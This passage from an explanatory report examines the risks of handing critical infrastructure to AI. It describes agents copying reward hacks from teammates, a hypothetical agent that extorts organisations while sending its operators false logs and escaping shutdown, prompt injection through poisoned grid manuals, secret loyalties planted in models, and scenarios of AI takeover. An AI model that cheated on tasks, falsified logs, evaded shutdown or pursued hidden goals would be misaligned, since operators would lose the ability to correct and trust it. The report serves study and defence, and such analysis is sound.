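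CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. These were fewer than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but they belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency call centres, which had bought the software to protect themselves. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Other large American airlines recovered sooner, so the harm from a shared fault also depends on each company's own arrangements.

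Utilities that rent a model from the same AI company could all receive a faulty update on the same day. They would easily notice an update that crashed their computers. But if the update made the model slightly underestimate how much reserve power a grid needs, they might all hold too little reserve for months before a large power station failed and somebody found the error.

Using different models would help, but AI agents can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. When agents that rarely cheated alone saw a shared record of their teammates' work that included a cheat that had passed, 94 percent of them cheated too. Rejecting the cheat reduced the copying, but 34 percent still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned down a teammate's attempt.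 In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

A cheating rate measured on agents working alone may therefore greatly underestimate how often agents cheat in a team. In California, several agents already share the work of reviewing outages, though a human still makes each decision. Vaid's results suggest that in such a team, removing bad work from the shared record matters as much as rejecting it.

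### A power cut that stopped the traffic

Failures also spread from one sector to another. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its height, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and traffic lights went out at major junctions. Waymo's driverless taxis run on batteries and didn't lose power, but some stopped in the road because staff could not keep up with the cars' requests for confirmation.

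Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars.

An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly the staff can fall behind. If 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and the staff can answer 2,400 requests an hour, nobody waits long. If every car asks four times an hour, 3,200 requests arrive. After one hour, 800 are still waiting, and a car that asks then will stand still for 20 minutes. The requests are no harder to answer than before, but the power cut made all the cars need help at once. The company had only enough staff for requests that came at different times.

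Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) reported in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that the stalled cars blocked main roads and, according to at least one city official, got in the way of emergency vehicles. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark traffic lights. That explanation suits the company but is plausible, because human drivers also jam junctions when the lights are out, and police had to direct traffic by hand. Waymo paused its service that evening and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

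Waymo gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed "more decisively" and ask people for help less often. The human check had made each car safer but the whole fleet less reliable, so Waymo delegated more to the software. This was probably right for dark traffic lights, which the cars mostly handled well, but it would be a worse response to an emergency in which the cars needed help. In an article carried by LexisNexis, Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said that regulators should demand some proof that the cars will cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could damage the roads and cut the mobile network the cars use to reach the staff.

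Failures spread between sectors long before AI. During the Texas freeze, utilities cut power to some districts to save the grid. Some of those districts contained gas wells and compressors that supplied the power stations, so the stations got even less fuel. Nobody had marked all the gas sites as essential. An AI system with maps of both networks might have noticed the problem before the winter began.

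AI can also connect sectors that have no physical link. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and infrastructure security, points out that failures can spread through shared models, data and suppliers. Maps of pipes and cables don't show these connections. A water company and a bank may depend on the same AI provider without either of them knowing. A grid operator could also need electricity to restore electricity, if the software for restarting the grid runs in a distant data centre. The data centre may have its own generators, but the communication links to it also need electricity, and many mobile phone masts have batteries that last only a few hours.

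### Breaking in

An attacker can cause any of these failures on purpose, and AI has made breaking in much cheaper. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. They succeeded in every run they completed, without human help. Unlike earlier networks of this kind, this one had no deliberate weakness for the models to find. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. As recently as April, the institute had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

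The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. Still, the network was not an easy target, since an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time under the same general conditions.

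Getting into a company's network is also only part of an attack on infrastructure. The attacker still has to reach the operational technology, which utilities try to keep separate, and then know enough about the physical process to do damage. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had entered the electricity companies' office networks months earlier and used the time to learn how the operators controlled the substations. AI might greatly shorten that preparation, but we can't tell from the British test by how much.

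Delegation can also let an attacker do more with a single break-in. An attacker has to tamper with a grid's frequency relays one by one, but one who breaks into software that schedules electric-car charging can start charging all the cars it manages with one set of commands. Control centres already put many devices under one system without AI, but AI gives companies a reason to connect more, because it can coordinate more devices than people could.

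### Misleading a grid assistant

An attacker may not need to break into the control system if the AI reads documents that the attacker can change. Language models receive their instructions and the documents they consult as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a manual can work like an order from the user. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker can also plant a false fact instead of an instruction, and the model may rely on it.

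Thapa and colleagues describe how false information could lead to an unsafe action on a power grid. In their scenario, a transmission company buys an AI assistant to help with faults and maintenance. The assistant draws on engineering manuals, network notes, fault reports and supplier advice, and somebody tampers with one of these sources. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure, and a tired operator with too many alarms accepts it. The action puts more load on neighbouring equipment. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which makes it harder to find out what went wrong.

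California's grid operator already has an agent that looks up procedures and cites them. Citations are good protection against a model that invents things, but in the hypothetical case where the manual itself contains a false passage, they would help little and might even make the bad advice more convincing.

Thapa and colleagues use the example to explain a framework with five parts. It covers what AI newly allows attackers and defenders to do, how an attacker gets in through data, models and suppliers, how the failure spreads to other systems, who really has authority over the outcome, and whether the organisation can respond and recover. Security specialists would normally label the incident something like "data poisoning", which describes how it began but not why one false document could strain a regional grid. The framework does not estimate how likely any of this is. It is most useful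 as a checklist for a utility that has tested its model thoroughly but has not checked who can edit the manuals.

Models differ a lot in how easily planted text misleads them. Faisal reports that in Gray Swan's tests, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 94.3 percent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, although they cheat more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. So a utility that chose a model only for its low cheating rate could end up with one that is easier to mislead.

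### Does AI help the defenders more?

The same abilities let defenders find their own weaknesses first. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November 2026 that AI "is enabling vulnerabilities to be found and fixed faster than ever" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The developers of Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Attackers can't use a fixed flaw against an updated computer, so defenders could gain the advantage in the long run.

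For now, the NCSC expects attackers to gain more from AI than defenders. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. In a power station, for example, an attacker's agent can fail and try again, but a defender's agent that wrongly blocks a connection may shut down the plant it is supposed to protect. The plant's owner therefore has good reason to make the agent ask before acting.

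Attacks rose some time after the warnings. In September, attacks had not risen to match the record number of fixes. By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but the attackers were using familiar tools to exploit familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In the headline of *Cyber chief*, a statement from the same month, the NCSC said that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. If attackers keep exploiting familiar weaknesses, utilities can prevent many of these attacks with ordinary measures such as better passwords and prompt updates.

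The most important equipment is hard to update quickly. A factory or power station may keep the same controller for 20 years and be able to change its software only during a planned shutdown. Some manufacturers have gone out of business and can't fix flaws in their products. If AI finds a flaw in an office program, the owner can often fix it within days, but a flaw it finds in an old pump controller may remain for years. The owner's best protection is then to keep the pump off any network an attacker can reach. Connecting the pump to an AI system that manages the whole waterworks would remove that protection.

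## Can people take control back once an AI system runs a service?

Many failures that come with delegation do little lasting harm if people notice them and take over in time. If a model recommends too little reserve power, for example, staff who find the error before a large power station fails can raise the reserve. A utility can measure how likely its staff are to catch and correct such errors in time, much as it measures the reliability of a pump.

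People could take control back without switching the AI system off. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a town controls its water supply if it can decide how clean the water should be and reliably get it that clean, whether people or software operate the valves. The town can also lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance if the software stops and nobody remembers how to run the plant.

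Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control. People must be able to set and change goals, they need a working control loop and enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and the goals of the system's parts must fit the goals of the whole. A water company that delegates its plant to AI could lose any of these. Replacing the software may cost so much that the company can't change its goals, or the software may filter out readings that would have revealed a problem. After staff cuts, the company may have enough people to deal with one broken pump but not thirty. The software may also save electricity by letting the water pressure fall. The definition is so broad that a broken thermostat counts as a small loss of control, so it is little help in identifying which losses are dangerous. It is more useful for working out what people would need to take over.

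### The time people have

For human oversight to work, people have to finish four steps before the damage is done:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, similarly define loss of control as the inability to halt or reverse an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They studied a generic AI company, based on what real companies have published, that uses its own coding agents. One of their concerns is a 30-minute delay in monitoring. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions before anybody saw the first.

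People have very little time to take back control of a trading system. Knight Capital's faulty router cost the firm more than $10 million a minute, so a firm that could afford to lose $100 million would have had less than ten minutes for all four steps. Knight's staff took 45 minutes, partly because they misdiagnosed the fault. They could have stopped sending orders without diagnosing it, because a broker that does this loses business but is fairly safe.

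A reservoir gives operators more time but has no such safe state, since the river keeps flowing in whether the gate is open or shut. Suppose an automatic controller at Lake Mendocino wrongly keeps the extra 14 million cubic metres of water when a storm is five days away. If the river below the dam can carry 50 cubic metres a second more than flows into the lake, releasing the extra water takes a little over three days. The operators therefore have less than two days to notice the error, diagnose it and decide what to do. If they take three, part of the extra water will still be in the lake when the storm arrives.

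The four times vary from shift to shift, so a utility would need to know how often its staff finish in time, not just how long they take on average. It could plant faults in a simulator, or wrong recommendations in routine work, and count how often staff respond in time. It would need many tests, because a crew that fails 14 percent of the time still has a 5 percent chance of passing 20 in a row. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the utility would need about 300 successes in a row.

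### Why a person in the loop may not help

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why it is hard for people to supervise automatic equipment. Designers automate what they can because they consider people unreliable, then leave the rest to people. The operator has to watch for failures and take over when one happens. But even a motivated person can watch a display closely for only about half an hour if almost nothing on it changes.

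Bainbridge also pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault. If a tank starts to leak, the controller opens the inlet valve further and the water level stays the same. An operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the level begins to drop. By then the leak has used up the spare capacity that would have given people time to act.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had several of these features. Uber was testing an automated car with a safety driver on board. According to the accident investigation that Chin and colleagues cite, the car detected Elaine Herzberg crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking away until about a second before the impact. She had no reason to expect trouble on a road the car had driven many times, and the car gave her no useful warning.

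People who do pay attention can still suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence should make them doubt it. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid noticed 97 percent of the important events, while those with one noticed only 59 percent of the events the aid failed to point out, although their instruments displayed them correctly.

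Wrong suggestions from an AI system can mislead experts too. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system, and the researchers had deliberately made 12 of these wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right but 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

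These figures let us estimate how many of an AI system's errors reviewers would catch. Suppose the system is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and reviewers never overrule it when it is right. If reviewers erred independently of it, at a rate of 18 percent, only 0.9 percent of cases would end in error. If they erred as often as the experienced radiologists did when given wrong suggestions, the figure would be 2.7 percent. At the beginners' rate, it would be 4 percent. Review would still help, and the result would be better than either group managed alone, but beginners would remove only a fifth of the system's errors.

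The bias could be weaker in control rooms than in this experiment, because operators work in teams and can compare a recommendation with several instruments, while each radiologist worked alone from a single image. It could also be stronger, because nearly a quarter of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong, and operators whose software has been right for months have much less reason to be suspicious than the radiologists did.

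### Skills that fade

Bainbridge expected operators to lose the skills they no longer used, and the best recent evidence of this comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres used AI in only some examinations, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after.

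A fall of about a fifth in three months is large, but the study was not a randomised trial, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The doctors also did 1,382 examinations after the change, including those with AI, compared with 795 before, so tiredness may explain part of the fall.

Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) that support the same conclusion, though they measured something slightly different. People solved fraction problems or answered reading questions with an AI assistant, which the researchers then took away without warning. In the fraction task, those who had used the assistant gave up more often and solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for those who had never had it. People are unlikely to forget fractions in one session, so the assistant may have reduced their willingness to struggle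 with a problem more than their ability to solve it.

Airline pilots, like control-room operators, supervise automation that rarely fails. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation reduced or switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding what to do next and recognising instrument failures. If the same is true of grid operators, they will still know how to open a breaker after years of relying on AI, but may no longer be good at judging which one to open.

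The size of the loss in a control room is hard to predict. The endoscopists still did many examinations without AI, so they got regular practice that the operators of a fully automated plant would not. But grid operators already rehearse emergencies in simulators, and the endoscopists in the study had no equivalent. Bainbridge thought the most successful automation might need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get the least practice.

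Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. Chin and colleagues give the example of lighting a fire by rubbing sticks together, which few people can do now that shops sell matches. The same is true of infrastructure only if the AI system is as dependable as the supply of matches, or if there is another fallback when it fails.

### Cutting the power

Even a skilled crew needs a way to stop the AI system. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University report from October, that US authorities could not lawfully cut off an AI system's electricity fast enough.

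The scenario involves a moderately dangerous system, because officials in an obvious national emergency might simply ignore the legal obstacles. A mid-sized company licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and demands payments that it calls consulting fees. It creates new accounts for itself and sends the company false logs, so the company's monitoring reveals nothing. The licence gives the model's developer no way to switch the agent off.

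Colgan and colleagues place cutting the power at the end of a series of responses, because it is the costliest and least precise.

| Response | Who would do it | Why it might fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect the problem | The developer or the company using the model | The agent hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect the agent and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has passwords that nobody knows about |
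| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on computers the developer doesn't control |
| Shut down the site | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or has been hacked |
| Force network companies to cut its connections | Internet and data centre companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are weak or untested |
| Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent runs abroad |

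The report identifies five ways in which a power cut could fail. For example, the computers the agent runs on may be hard to find, backup power may keep the data centre running, and it may be unclear how the law applies or which institution would have to act. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the agent could be at any of many small sites. Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the realistic route if companies won't act voluntarily. They also assume that the agent can't quickly copy itself elsewhere, and cutting the power won't work at all if it can.

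Data centres switch to backup power very readily. On 22 July 2026, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia made data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts leave the grid within two minutes, although the rest of the grid was still live. This was the largest event of its kind that PJM, the regional grid operator, had experienced. Preliminary findings published with *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) indicate that the data centres returned within half an hour. In July 2024, a lightning strike disconnected about 1,500 megawatts of load, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Most of it stayed on backup power for hours, until people reconnected it by hand, according to POWER Magazine. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US government even told data centres on the East Coast to use their backup generators so that homes would have more power for air conditioning,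 as Hale (2026) reported in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*.

If a utility cut off a data centre's power, the first effect would probably be that its backup generators started. Many sites store enough diesel for a day or two, and the authorities could block further deliveries. They could also order the operator to turn the generators off, but an operator willing to do that could turn off the servers instead. Cutting the grid supply matters most when nobody at the site will cooperate, which is also when the generators are most likely to keep running.

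The sudden loss of a large data centre would also affect the grid, though the July event suggests this is manageable. Demand across PJM's region fell by nearly 4 percent in about a minute, and the frequency rose from 60 to 60.092 hertz. Operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, inside the 30 the rules allow.

Software can act faster than a court. A bill described by DW would have AI companies disable or throttle a dangerous system's processes instead of relying on a physical switch. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Automating the shutdown removes the slow human steps but adds the risk of false alarms. If a monitor checked 1,000 AI systems every hour and wrongly shut one down in every 100,000 checks, it would cause a false shutdown about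 every four days. That would be a nuisance for coding agents, but for systems that run water plants it could be worse than most of the faults the monitor was meant to catch.

### A switch nobody dares to use

A utility has an easier technical problem than the officials in the Brown report, because it knows where its software runs and can disconnect it. It may still be unable to manage without it. Suppose the staff suspect a fault, and let p be the probability that they are right. H is the harm if the software is faulty and they leave it on, and C is the cost of switching it off. Switching off is worthwhile when

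p × H > C, or p > C / H

If H is $200 million and running the service by hand costs an extra $2 million, the staff should switch the AI off once they are 1 percent sure that something is wrong. If they have no fallback and switching it off causes a $100 million outage, they should wait until they are 50 percent sure. Collecting that much evidence takes time, so having no fallback also delays the decision, and the staff may miss the deadline even if everyone acts sensibly.

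The people who decide may also give C too much weight, because an outage does immediate damage that they will be blamed for, while the harm from leaving the system running is uncertain and may fall on others. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that AI companies have seen warning signs in their own models and found reasons to dismiss them, partly because switching off a model means losing revenue. Companies do sometimes withdraw a product, however. Formal authority can also favor expansion. In the published safety frameworks they examined, Carlucci and colleagues found somebody with the authority to expand a model's use but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. Companies may have such a person and not say so.

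Dependence usually grows without anyone choosing it. A company automates a task, the staff who used to do it leave, and other services come to rely on the faster result. Each step can be reasonable, but each one increases dependence. *Can't we just unplug it?*, an online essay, argues that people may also not notice how powerful an AI system has become until it is too late to unplug it.

### Services that went back to manual running

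Several companies and utilities have lost or withdrawn their automation without a disaster. When Waymo suspended its service, passengers had other ways to travel, and operators at Google's cooling plants could switch off the AI and return to the ordinary controls at any time.

The Swedish payments company Klarna handed much of its customer service to an AI assistant, then reversed course. Chin and colleagues recount that in its first month, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations and took less than two minutes for routine queries that had taken people eleven. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 people, and the company cut back on hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna started to recruit people again. It could recover from the mistake because a customer with a billing problem can wait, and because new staff learn the work fairly quickly. A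 power company that had laid off its control-room operators could not replace them so easily.

Infrastructure has also survived the sudden loss of ordinary automation. After the attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015, staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power to customers within about six hours. The companies ran parts of their networks without normal computer control for more than two months. They could do so because the breakers still worked by hand and the staff knew how to use them.

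In March 2019, a cyberattack locked computers throughout Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with 35,000 employees. Its smelters kept running with more manual work, but the division that makes shaped aluminium parts temporarily fell to about half its normal output. Staff followed printed instructions, and some retired employees came back to work. The attack cost Hydro tens of millions of dollars. The company could accept lower output while it recovered, but a grid operator can do that only by cutting off customers.

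Hydro's retired workers had learned their jobs before computers ran so much of the plant. A utility that hands its control room to AI today could call on such people for perhaps 20 or 30 years. After that, nobody would remember running the service by hand, and the utility would have to make its staff practice doing so.

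## How could concentrated control over infrastructure lead to catastrophe?

A country can recover from a blackout that kills a few hundred people. Researchers who study catastrophic risk usually mean something much larger. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested in 2008 that ten million deaths would count as a global catastrophe and ten thousand would not. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses the stricter standard of existential catastrophe, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Both extinction and a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would qualify.

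*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that evidence for one step towards human extinction is not evidence for the whole path. For example, evidence that an AI failure could black out a region doesn't show that the region could never recover. Concentrated control over infrastructure could lead to catastrophe in at least four ways.

| Route | Main steps | What it assumes |
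| --- | --- | --- |
| Accident | A widely used AI system fails, several services stop, and repairs take months | Fallbacks fail too, and outside help is too small |
| Seizure by a few people | A small group commands the systems, and the staff who could have refused its orders are gone | The AI obeys the group, and enough infrastructure is within its reach |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI | An AI system with goals its operators don't share gains access, then acts when people can't stop it | It is capable enough, and it can do without most human workers |
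| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions replace people one step at a time until people can no longer change course | Competition moves faster than regulation |

### A blackout that lasts for months

In August 2003, a blackout hit about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Parts of New York City had no power for more than a day. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in the city, or 11 per million residents. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, households went without electricity for 84 days on average, according to a survey by Nishant Kishore and colleagues. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the following February, or about 900 per million. Puerto Rico's outage was roughly 70 times as long as New York's, and about 80 times as many people died per million, so deaths seem to grow roughly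 in proportion to an outage's length.

The comparison is rough because the hurricane also destroyed homes and blocked roads. But many of the deaths came from the loss of services. Families in Kishore's survey attributed about a third of deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care.

A year-long blackout of the whole United States would kill about 1.4 million people at a rate of 11 deaths per million people per day. The toll could be much higher, because Puerto Rico received food, fuel and generators from the mainland, and nobody could supply the whole country in the same way, but any estimate of how much higher is a guess. At a congressional hearing in 2008, a congressman described a novel in which 90 percent of Americans die within a year of losing power. William Graham, who chaired a commission on the threat, replied that this was in the correct range, but added that there was no experience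 of such a loss to go by.

The weakest part of this scenario is the assumption that the outage would last long enough to cause a catastrophe. Software faults seldom cause long blackouts, because the equipment still works once somebody restarts it. After the Iberian blackout of 2025, Spain restored power to nearly everyone by the next morning. Outages that last for months usually involve broken equipment, and a large transformer can take two years or more to replace.

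Software can also break equipment. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that repeatedly disconnected it from the grid and reconnected it out of sync. To cause a months-long blackout, a faulty AI system would have to get past the protective devices and do similar damage at a great many sites before staff disconnected the system.

A long failure of payments might be easier to survive than people expect. In 1970 a strike closed most of Ireland's banks for about six months. People kept paying with cheques that nobody could cash until the banks reopened, and pubs and shops accepted them because they knew their customers. This would be harder in a modern city, where fewer people know their shopkeepers and many no longer carry cash. But the food, fuel and workers would still be there, so a government could ration supplies while engineers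 repaired the system.

An accident is more likely to become a catastrophe if something else goes wrong at the same time. Bales describes how separate harms could make each other worse, which he calls a polycrisis. During a blackout in wartime, for instance, repair crews might be unable to travel, and false reports could send them to the wrong places. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate.

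### Workers who can refuse

On 13 March 1920, rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled and called a general strike. Workers shut down the city's electricity, gas and trams, and many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders. He could not run the capital without their cooperation, and he gave up after four days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could give a model a secret loyalty, so that it works normally for its users until it has a chance to help that person take power. A small group could also keep the best AI for planning and hacking to itself.

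Replacing staff with AI can remove people who might refuse a harmful order, in infrastructure as well as in armies and governments. Suppose a president orders a power company to cut off a city that supports the opposition. If the order needs the help of 200 employees, each with an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, about ten can be expected to refuse. If AI has reduced the staff to 20, the expected number falls to one, and there is a 36 percent chance that nobody refuses. If AI has replaced all the staff, the president needs only the AI system to comply.

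Workers can also use their power to bring down elected governments. In May 1974, loyalist strikers in Northern Ireland, who opposed a new government in which Protestants and Catholics shared power, cut the electricity supply so severely that the government collapsed within two weeks. Automation would have removed that threat as well. Still, a visible strike that depends on thousands of people continuing to agree is usually easier to end than control by a few people who need nobody's agreement.

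Fragmentation is the main reason to doubt that somebody could seize power through infrastructure. The United States has about 3,000 electricity utilities and 50,000 community water systems, with different owners, equipment and passwords. A group that captured one of them would control service in only a small part of the country. Britain and France have less of this protection because each has a single electricity system operator, although local companies run the wires that reach most homes.

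To govern a country by controlling its power supply, a group would still need armed people or machines to guard the control rooms, since opponents could cut lines or reconnect substations by hand. The group would also have to trust its AI systems. After dismissing the staff who could check them, it might not notice if a system was pursuing its own goals. An attempted coup could therefore allow a misaligned AI to take over.

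### A few suppliers behind many utilities

Fragmentation could fail to protect utilities that share an AI supplier. If many of the 3,000 utilities rented the same model, a secret loyalty trained into it would give one person influence over every utility that used it.

The market for cloud computing, where most companies run such models, is fairly concentrated but not becoming more so. Amazon had 26 percent of it in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 percent and Google 16 percent, according to Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Their combined share of 61 percent is slightly lower than the 63 percent a year earlier that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gives, and the same as in 2023. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's share and adding the results:

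concentration index = 26² + 19² + 16² + 4² + 4² + 3² + …

This comes to about 1,360 for cloud computing. American merger guidelines call a market moderately concentrated above 1,000 and highly concentrated above 1,800.

The supply of AI models is more concentrated. At the end of 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that 40 percent of companies' spending on access to language models went to Anthropic, 27 percent to OpenAI and 21 percent to Google. Those three shares alone give a concentration index of 2,770. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and market shares change quickly. The companies are also less separate than the figures suggest, because Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested billions in OpenAI. Further up the supply chain, only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

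A software supplier can cut off a company that runs infrastructure. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery in India, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara's staff lost access to their email and documents. The company went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. The refinery could keep running because Microsoft's software didn't control it. If it had, Microsoft, or a government able to pressure Microsoft, would have had far more influence by threatening a suspension.

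Suppliers' market shares overstate the current danger to infrastructure. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted banks, airlines and messaging apps around the world for much of a day, but it did not bring down power grids, whose operators run essential controls on their own computers. A model supplier's share will matter more if utilities begin to use rented models to operate equipment, not just to give advice.

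### An AI system with its own goals

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The cheating agents in Gray Swan's tests were misaligned in a small way. A catastrophe would need an AI system whose goals conflicted with human interests over a long period, and which hid this until people could no longer stop it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) links the severity of such a loss of control to how important the setting is and how much access people have granted. It also reports that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a developer could miss the problem before release.

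Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI systems on human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he meant that AI systems would make the important decisions on Earth, and that even the US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military (quoted in Wells, *Driverless*, 2026). Many people might die during the transition, or soon afterwards if humans could not keep the environment habitable.

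In an interview published by Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the risk over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers go ahead at full speed. If they don't slow down, he sees about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year. These are personal estimates, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. But Christiano knows the industry unusually well. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September and wrote then that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

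The developers' own assessments are more reassuring about existing models. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe misalignment that affects everything they do and that nobody has noticed. If one did, however, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Most of the reassurance therefore comes from Anthropic's judgment that the models are probably well behaved and unlikely to have strong hidden abilities.

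Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined these claims in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low in July, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says none of its conclusions were changed.

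METR judged the models of July 2026, while Christiano was talking about those of the next few years, so they disagree less than they seem to. If limited capability is the main protection, that protection will weaken with each new generation of models. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that a model could have learned in training to do well on the existing tests.

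An AI system capable enough to take over might not need anyone to give it control of infrastructure. Two OpenAI models have already broken into a well-protected simulated company network without help. Christiano said in a lecture that a more capable system could also recruit human allies or set groups with conflicting aims against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut AI down, ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI system, the government or a technology company was causing the trouble.

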